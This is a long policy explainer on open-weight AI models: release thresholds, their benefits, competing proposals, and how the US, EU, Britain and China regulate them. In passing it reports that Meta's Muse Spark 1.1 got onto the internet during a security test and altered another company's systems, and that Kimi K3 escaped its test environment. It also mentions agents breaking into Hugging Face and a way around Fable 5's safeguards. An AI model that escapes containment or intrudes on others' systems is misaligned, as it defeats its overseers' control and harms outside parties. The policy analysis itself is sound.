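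A model is too dangerous to release openly when the risks it creates exceed society's resilience to them. There is no formula for weighing the two, so the developer has to make an overall judgement. The same model could be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next if, for example, DNA suppliers had started screening every order in the meantime.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should meet a stricter threshold than a closed one. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a closed model, and its developer's filters and bans stop 95 of them. If the developer published the weights, all 100 could use the model, 20 times as many. To keep the expected harm the same, the open model would have to enable much less harm per person. The difference between the two thresholds is smaller when the closed model's safeguards work badly.

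Developers should also test the two kinds of model differently. They can judge a closed model with its protections in place, but they should judge an open one by the worst that a well-equipped group could make of it. They then put the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after other people alter the model | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows reports of problems |
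| Yellow | Tolerable only with precautions | Releases the model in stages, restricts it to vetted users, or offers it through an API while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and reassesses the model |

Websites, other companies and governments have to limit the damage if a developer learns only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone.

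Tse and colleagues give the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example, but the two-week delay Axios reported is too short for a hospital or a power company to prepare.

The framework is more concrete than most company policies, but it leaves developers a lot of discretion. Z.ai would classify its own models, and it has a commercial reason to rate them green or yellow. The framework also leaves unclear whose resilience counts. Tse and colleagues refer to "the receiving society", but published weights reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences.

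Another difficulty is that open models well below the closed frontier need only light checks under the framework. That frontier keeps rising, so a model that trails it by a wide margin in 2028 could be more dangerous than any model of 2026. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether small increases have added up.

### What people would lose

Safety researchers need open weights for experiments that an API does not allow, such as examining which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on them. Open models also let scientists repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who simulated how people behave online, including how they insult one another. A closed model's filters would have suppressed much of that behaviour.

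Some research requires more than a model's weights. For example, tracing a bias to its source usually requires the training data, which few developers publish. Closed developers could give selected researchers deeper access to their models, but the developers would then decide who got to study those models.

Defenders have benefited from open-weight models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's investigation of the July break-in, which turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. Staff first sent the attack records to closed models, whose filters blocked them because they contained real attack commands. Staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. None of the passwords and keys in the records left the company.

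Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, took the incident as evidence that limits on American models only make the country less competitive when Chinese models do the same tasks. But Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version of their models in advance, though defenders would still have to send confidential records to those developers.

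Privacy matters outside security too. A hospital or bank may be unable to send its records to another company, because the law forbids it or its customers would object. It can avoid sending them by running a model on its own machines.

Open models also make it cheaper to start a business. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and a start-up could download them for free. The saving is far greater for today's leading models. Özcan and colleagues cite a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, about twice the number a year earlier, but they acknowledge that few studies have directly measured the economic value of open models. Open weights do little to weaken the companies that dominate chips and cloud computing.

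For many countries, the alternative to an open model is a foreign company's service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions, or clusters of data centres, in only 39 countries. The United States and China together had 49 regions with AI chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A government or university elsewhere can download a smaller model, adapt it to a local language and keep using it whatever happens abroad. It can also decide what the model should refuse to discuss.

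Many of these benefits do not require the newest model. Restricting only the most capable open models would leave local-language tools and most start-ups unharmed at first, because existing models would remain available. Defenders and safety researchers would be harmed sooner, because defenders need models similar to those attackers use, and researchers need models similar to those that might behave dangerously. Everyone else would lose more over time if closed models kept improving and open ones did not.

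### Competing proposals

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued for keeping dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They compared this to nuclear nonproliferation and also called for deterring rival states and staying competitive. They reasoned that if one small group could use a model to cause mass deaths, the most capable models' weights and the chips behind them need tight control.

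Critics doubt the comparison between controlling AI models and controlling nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published an essay pointing out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even so, controlling them took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training a frontier model, but much less so once its weights are published, because anyone can copy the weights and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

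Others accept that dangerous abilities will spread and want to use the time before they do. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called this time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when a leading company first demonstrates an ability and ends when the ability is widely available. Software companies could use it to fix flaws, and health authorities could use it to prepare for outbreaks. Toner considered this approach more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. Reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, so governments that wanted to prevent the spread would have to police a growing number of ordinary computers.

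In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for keeping open models available and investing in resilience, meaning protections that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as email filters and secure software. They said a model often cannot detect misuse, because a marketer and a fraudster can make the same request for a persuasive email. They also argued that if everyone depended on a few closed models, a failure in one could affect all of society.

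Gomes argues against restriction for a different reason, that it would push people towards places where nobody can see what they do. They might obtain models informally, depend more on foreign cloud companies or switch to providers outside Western rules. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

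These examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither involved a limit on publishing weights. Copying a file is easier than smuggling a chip, so evasion might be worse for weights. Even so, a restriction that some people evade can reduce misuse, as removing deepfake models from popular websites probably does.

Gomes would leave weights open and build controls into hardware, so that chips could verify what they run. This would require new chips, an international body to supervise them, and safeguards to stop governments from using the system to spy on people. Older chips without these controls would remain in use for years.

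Özcan and colleagues want developers to release models in tiers, with more openness for models they have shown to be safe. Most models could stay open. Only verified researchers might be allowed to download the weights of a more dangerous model, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other people could use the model in a controlled environment without seeing the weights. Özcan and colleagues concede that some future models might never be safe to open.

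Tiered access would preserve a good deal of research, but it depends on every recipient keeping the weights secret, and the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked.

### Where the proposals part

Nearly all these writers want better defences, and few would restrict ordinary models. They disagree about what should happen when a developer is about to publish a model that could help people cause a disaster.

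If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, Toner's buffer is long enough for quick software fixes but not for slower preparations. A short lag also means that withholding one model achieves less, because another developer will soon publish something similar.

Some people expect even a modest lag between closed and open models to be enough for governments to contain misuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, thought an open model might match a leading closed one about a year later. By then, he argued, governments with vastly stronger AI could find and stop a terrorist group that used the open model. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) quotes and rejects this view because stopping such groups would require worldwide surveillance that no country could impose alone. Kokotajlo's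 argument also relies on closed models pulling much further ahead in ability, but so far the best open models have roughly kept pace.

People also disagree about whether one country's limits would achieve much. An American ban on publishing weights in the autumn of 2026 would have stopped the release of Amazon's Ergo but not the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hedlin argues that an American withdrawal would leave the world with more dangerous Chinese models, and wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to companies that build safer open ones. He adds that the two governments could agree on common rules more easily if both countries published frontier models, since each would be giving up something comparable.

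Those who favour limits can reply that very few organisations can train such models and that most are in the United States or China, so an agreement between the two governments could cover nearly all of them. Covering them will become harder if training keeps getting cheaper. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expected controls on who gets AI to become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and urged societies to adapt in addition to using controls. Markus Anderljung, a co-author, had called for restraint with frontier models a year earlier.

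People also differ on whether defence can keep up. In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the alarm might be greater than the threat, partly because of Kimi K3's limited results in the joint British and American test. Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better a few months later, which weakens that reassurance.

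The answer probably varies by harm. Resilience is a plausible strategy against hacking, at least for organisations that install updates. Defence against a contagious disease is slower, and a single failure could be catastrophic, so the case for withholding a model is stronger if tests show that it gives real help to someone trying to cause an outbreak. Victims of fake sexual images have little defence once the pictures circulate.

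Finally, people differ in how much they fear concentrated power. Those who mainly fear terrorists may accept that a few companies and governments hold the strongest models, while those who mainly fear these companies and governments may accept more misuse in return for wider access. Open weights distribute power only partly, since the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and authoritarian governments can download the models too. But any restriction on access, including tiered access, gives someone the power to decide who is trustworthy.

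## How has the United States responded?

No American law prohibits developers from publishing a model's weights. Federal officials have studied open models since 2023, exempted them from controls on closed ones, and promoted American versions as an alternative to Chinese ones. Their most forceful measures of 2026 targeted a developer of closed models and the trade in chips. Controls on chips and distillation could slow the spread of new open models by making them harder to build. Most other measures can only limit the harm, or the dependence on China, that results after a model is released.

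### From the 2023 order to the 2025 Action Plan

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also directed the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's report, published in July 2024, found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and stay ready to act if they grew. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

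California came closer to regulating open models. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. Open-model developers objected that they could not shut down a copy on someone else's machine, and they feared liability for what others did to their models. Lawmakers narrowed the shutdown requirement and specified that a fine-tuned version would count as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

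Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, supported the bill, while Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that it singled out large models, whatever people used them for, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. His stated reason did not concern open weights.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open weights. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the threshold for the controls also depended on open models. A closed model needed no licence if it took less computation to train than a model as good as the best open one would need. Each stronger open release could therefore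 have freed more closed models from control. The reasoning was sound, since restricting an ability achieves little when people can download it, but it let whoever released the next leading open model change the government's limit. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models. It proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power, and let developers decide whether to publish their models. Özcan and colleagues noted that the US government had come to see advanced open-weight models as geostrategically valuable, because countries that build on American models are less likely to depend on Chinese ones.

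### The June 2026 order on Claude

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreigner access to them. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a public rule. It had previously used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China.

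Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all customers, including Americans. Its other models remained available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that officials worried that a way around Fable 5's safeguards might let people use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written evidence.

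Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), the company said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders could not check its account. But its warning is plausible, because testers regularly find jailbreaks in closed models.

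By the end of June, the Commerce Department had allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. The department then lifted the controls, GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported. Customers regained access on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, nearly three weeks after losing it.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after Lutnick's letter. GLM-5.2 was much weaker than Anthropic's best models at building exploits, so it did not replace what the government had cut off. But officials could not withdraw it the way they had withdrawn an American model worldwide, by writing to one company.

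The order could limit misuse of two closed models, but it did nothing to reduce the spread of open ones, except perhaps by interrupting for 19 days any attempts to distil Claude. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places the episode in a long history of officials trying to avoid controlling too little or too much. The shutdown also took the models away from customers who may have been using them to find and fix flaws.

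### Why export law reaches chips more easily than published weights

Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that a technology must pass through and a government can block.

American export law covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country, and some releases of technology to foreigners in the United States. It suits chips because they are physical objects, few companies make the most advanced ones, and the government can fine the sellers.

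A closed model is a more awkward case. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights usually stay on servers in the United States, and only access to the model crosses the border. How far rules written for the movement of objects apply to such access is unsettled. In practice, though, the government can identify the developer, and the developer can switch the model off.

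U.S. export controls are hard to apply to published weights. The rules generally exclude information and software that anyone can freely obtain, and users can run the model without going through a company. When a Chinese developer uploads its own weights from China, nothing leaves the United States.

| Where a government could act | Who would have to comply | Possible effect on open models |
|---|---|---|
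| Chips and data centres | Chip makers, exporters and cloud companies | Slower training of new models |
| A closed model's service | The developer | Less distillation, but no effect on models already published |
| Weights before publication | The developer, if the government has authority over it | A release delayed or prevented |
| Weights after publication | Websites, cloud companies and users | A model that is harder to find or run, though nobody can recall it |

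Controlling weights before publication would do the most to limit their spread, and the United States could in principle require its own developers to get a licence before releasing them. An essay in Just Security, a website on law and national security, objects that this would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access, and that export controls do little about misuse inside the country. Such controls would also not stop a Chinese developer from releasing weights.

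Licensing could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system even so. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning may not extend to weights, which are billions of numbers that no one can read the way programmers read code.

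Officials would need different powers to keep Chinese models out of the American market. In one precedent, the Commerce Department used its authority over technology from foreign adversaries in 2024 to ban the sale of software from the Russian company Kaspersky in the United States. A similar ban could reduce American companies' use of a Chinese model, but a criminal abroad could still download it.

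### A federal review that reportedly leaves out open weights

In June 2026, Trump also issued Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. His administration then set up a voluntary programme in which the government reviews advanced models for safety. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the programme a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had still not published the programme's framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

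The programme apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed officials' suggestions that the government would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he thinks the campaign went too far by winning them an exemption from safety review.

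MacCarthy mainly argues that publishing weights does not make a model less dangerous. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test because the testing company had misconfigured its systems, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from the testing the closed one would need. Kimi K3, an open model, also escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

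MacCarthy's case is strong on this point because a developer cannot fix every copy of an open model after release, so a review beforehand matters more than it does for a closed model. Developers' own testing does not fill the gap, since most of the open releases that Paskov and colleagues reviewed met none of the standards they proposed. The government still examines some open models despite the exclusion. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and published its findings, but it had no power to delay a release.

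MacCarthy describes the programme as voluntary "in name only", since companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls. The government had just shown with its order on Claude that it was willing to use them. He wants Congress to make review permanent and mandatory, and to ban models that fail it.

Such a ban would be difficult to enforce. MacCarthy quotes reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all four. A banned model would still exist, but ordinary companies would avoid it, as they avoid other illegal goods. He compares this to gun bans, which governments enforce even though some criminals keep their guns.

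How well this would work depends on the model's size. Most people cannot run the largest models without renting servers, so orders to cloud companies could seriously hinder misuse by small groups. But a smaller model can run on a home computer, and one person can share copies with thousands of others. Cloud companies outside the United States could also keep offering a banned model. MacCarthy accepts that foreign servers and users are the real enforcement problem and that solving it would take cooperation with China. He would require any model sold in the United States to pass a safety review, partly to give China a reason to cooperate.

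Without such a law, the review cannot reduce the spread of open models. It may even give developers a slight incentive to release weights, if doing so lets them avoid federal scrutiny.

### The House investigation of Chinese models

In April 2026, two House committees began investigating why American companies were adopting Chinese open models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, released the results on November 20. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

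They focused on Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Airbnb runs them on American infrastructure, and neither it nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of the House report it reviewed.

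The committees called their examples illustrative, and three companies cannot show how common the practice is. Broader evidence suggests that it extends beyond them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026. In a letter quoted in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more room for customisation.

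The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compared this trend to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, many of them small and rural, bought the equipment because it worked and was cheap. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees fear that Chinese models will be harder to remove, because people can alter and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

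The comparison is only partly convincing. Network equipment needs repairs and updates from its maker, while a downloaded model keeps working if its developer disappears or turns hostile. Airbnb does not run Qwen on Alibaba's servers, so its customer data need not reach Alibaba. A company can still become dependent on a developer, because it has to accept the developer's terms to get newer versions. The committees point out that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. Replacing a model can also take months of work.

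Their security claims vary in strength. They cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs of American models. These findings officially support accusations that had come mainly from the affected companies, but they do not establish how much the outputs improved the Chinese models.

They also argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Their evidence is an American developer's report from September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, released five months earlier. That gap is within AISI's July estimate of four to seven months, so the finding suggests a steady lag more than a shrinking one. The finding is still alarming because Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for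 general release.

The committees made 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want regular government testing of Chinese models, a standard for where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Companies often do not know which models their suppliers use, so such a list could help them respond when someone discovers a flaw.

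These proposals would reduce American exposure to Chinese models but would not limit who can download them. A hospital, for example, would be less likely to run a model with hidden faults, but an attacker could still use the same model against the hospital. The committees' other ideas include sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying and building an American alternative.

Some security analysts think the danger justifies faster action. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a CAISI test in which one of DeepSeek's models helped with every hacking and scam request, while similar American models refused almost all of them. In an earlier report, CNAS (2026) argued for judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as how far behind they are. This is a useful addition to measuring the lag, since many attacks do not need the best model.

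### Chips in foreign data centres

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close that gap. The department said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

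Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to get a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

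The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres that share work count as one. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The department also restored or added licence requirements for chips going to several countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because it feared that buyers there would divert the chips.

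The rule is aimed at training and large commercial services. Training a leading model takes far more chips than the limit allows, but running one takes only a few, so the rule will hardly affect an attacker who has downloaded a Chinese model.

It could, however, slow the spread of future models by making them harder to train. Epoch AI considers the difference in spending on computing power the main reason that open models trail closed ones, so a tighter supply of chips might lengthen the lag and give defenders more time. How much more is uncertain, because Chinese developers can use domestic chips, smuggle American ones or find methods that need less computation. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the law and economics website Truth on the Market, argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and have serious unintended consequences, and for focusing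 instead on the companies that give people access to models.

A shortage of chips could also give Chinese developers more reason to publish their models' weights, since a company that cannot serve many customers on its own machines can let others run the model. If so, chip controls could reduce the quality of new open models without reducing their number.

The same rule formally removed most of the January 2025 export rule, including its special category for model weights. The United States therefore no longer has a general export category for the weights of advanced models, open or closed, but officials can still impose a requirement on one company, as Lutnick's letter shows.

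The United States has also begun to act against distillation. *Scaling Securely*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a White House memo on the subject and a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, but says gaps remain. Like chip controls, these measures could slow the release of new open models. Their effect depends on how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation, which is still disputed.

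### Support for American open models

Federal officials have tried both to hinder Chinese open models and to compete with them. The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which promotes open-weight models. In September 2026, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* reported on legislation to encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

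Supporters of open-weight models point out that most governments, universities and start-ups cannot build a frontier model and will adapt an open one instead. An article in Just Security argues that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, these users would turn to Chinese models, and China's progress would probably not slow. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed American systems and leave leadership in open ones to other countries.

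Open models are harder to fund because investors see less profit in a product that anyone can download. Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to pay developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and would not take shares in the companies. He also suggests that federal agencies prefer secure American open models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves. Closed developers could earn income from distillation, now a source of conflict, by selling American open developers the right to train on their models' outputs.

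This policy has a weakness as a response to misuse, because it increases the number of capable models that people can download. A safer American model would not remove a dangerous Chinese one from the internet, and criminals could choose whichever model refused the fewest requests. The policy would mainly benefit legitimate users, who would get a better-documented alternative without Chinese political censorship.

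The effect of subsidies on risk depends on how capable the American models are. An open model no more capable than the best Chinese one would add little risk, but one that matched the best closed models could shorten the delay that defenders rely on before open models catch up. Hedlin's safety criteria could help if the government withheld payment from developers that had not filtered dangerous material out of their training data. The criteria could not include safeguards that survive tampering, because nobody yet knows how to build them reliably.

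### State laws on frontier developers

After the veto of SB 1047, states shifted from trying to prevent dangerous releases to requiring information about them. Three states have passed similar laws. Their main requirements apply only to developers with large revenues, defined in California and New York as more than $500 million a year.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
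| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of these laws bans open release as such, and none exempts it. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. Before deploying a model, a large developer has to describe how it assessed catastrophic risks. It also has to explain how it protects its weights from theft, but this applies only to unreleased weights, so the law doesn't treat deliberate publication as a security failure.

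The duties work less well for open models after release. The developer of a closed model can discover an incident in its own records, but one that has published its model's weights may learn about an attack only from the police or the press. Auditors can check whether the developer tested the model properly before release, but not what thousands of other people did with their copies.

SB 53 could nevertheless prevent some releases, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the framework that the developer has published. If Meta or Amazon promised not to publish the weights of any model that gave novices real help with biological weapons, publishing them anyway would be illegal. But a company can avoid this by promising less, and the fine is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

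The laws probably have least effect on the Chinese developers that publish most of the strongest open models. Some may earn too little to face the main duties, and a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American offices. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot AI trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, with about 32 billion weights active for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

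## How have Europe, Britain, China and the United Nations responded?

Of the four, only the European Union has a law in force that sets safety duties for the most powerful open-weight models. Britain tests models and warns people about them but cannot stop a release. China has promoted open models for years, though in October 2026 its government proposed export controls that could restrict the strongest ones. United Nations bodies have studied the problem but have no power to regulate it.

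### The European exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Uploading a model to a public website counts as offering it. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

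Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties because people who build on an open model can examine it themselves. The other two still apply because published weights reveal little about the training data.

The exemption covers fewer models than people commonly call "open". The licence has to let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or set special terms for companies with many users. Meta's Llama licence sets such terms, so a Llama model would not qualify even though its weights are available online.

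### Why the exemption ends for the most powerful models

The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which are those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

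Openness gives other companies information but does not make a dangerous ability safer. The Act's preamble adds that early notice is especially valuable for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

The computing power used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its danger. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies nearly four times the threshold in computing power. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released a year later, was stronger, but by the same calculation, its training used only about a third of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on, for example, its abilities or its number of business users. But it would have to notice the model first, and people may have downloaded it by then.

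### What the Code of Practice asks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies. For models with systemic risk, signatories promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept and to check each model for four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control.

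The Code acknowledges that developers will struggle to monitor an open model after release. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. These measures help honest users more than they hinder criminals.

Signatories also have to protect a model's weights until they publish or delete them, unless people can already download a more capable model. Each stronger open release therefore exempts some closed models from the controls, as with the American export rule of January 2025.

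Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral were among the first to sign the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers, although Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open models.

### Who is responsible for an altered model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations.

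This rule spares small companies that adapt a model to their own work. It also means that people who remove a model's safeguards will almost never count as its developer, because removing them takes only a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the model. Criminal law may still apply to what they do with the altered copy, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

A developer can also try to stay outside the Act by excluding the European Union. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, excludes companies based there. If a company builds such a model into a product and sells it in the Union anyway, that company is responsible for both the model and the product under the guidelines.

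### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand information, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek's original R1, have until August 2027 to comply. No fine against the developer of an open-weight model seems to be public, but the Commission has had these powers for only four months.

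The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but such an order would not remove private copies of an open model.

EU rules cover foreign developers but are harder to enforce against them. A developer outside the Union must appoint a representative there if its open model poses systemic risk. If it ignores the rule and has no European office or customers, the Commission has little to seize. Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, has more to lose than a start-up that only uploads model files.

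European regulators have so far acted most visibly against Chinese online services. In 2025 a German data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app from their stores because it unlawfully sent users' data to China. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that measures like this don't affect people who run DeepSeek's open models on their own hardware.

### Britain's choice to test and warn

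Britain has no law on general-purpose AI models. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues expected the government to introduce a bill that year, probably resembling parts of the AI Act. By December 2026 it had not done so and had indicated that it wanted international principles first.

The British government measures what AI models can do and tells people to prepare. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) needs companies' cooperation to test unreleased closed models, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, AISI can test it without anyone's permission, whichever country it came from. AISI also publishes estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. The National Cyber Security Centre can use these to tell organisations how soon to expect stronger attacks and how quickly to install fixes.

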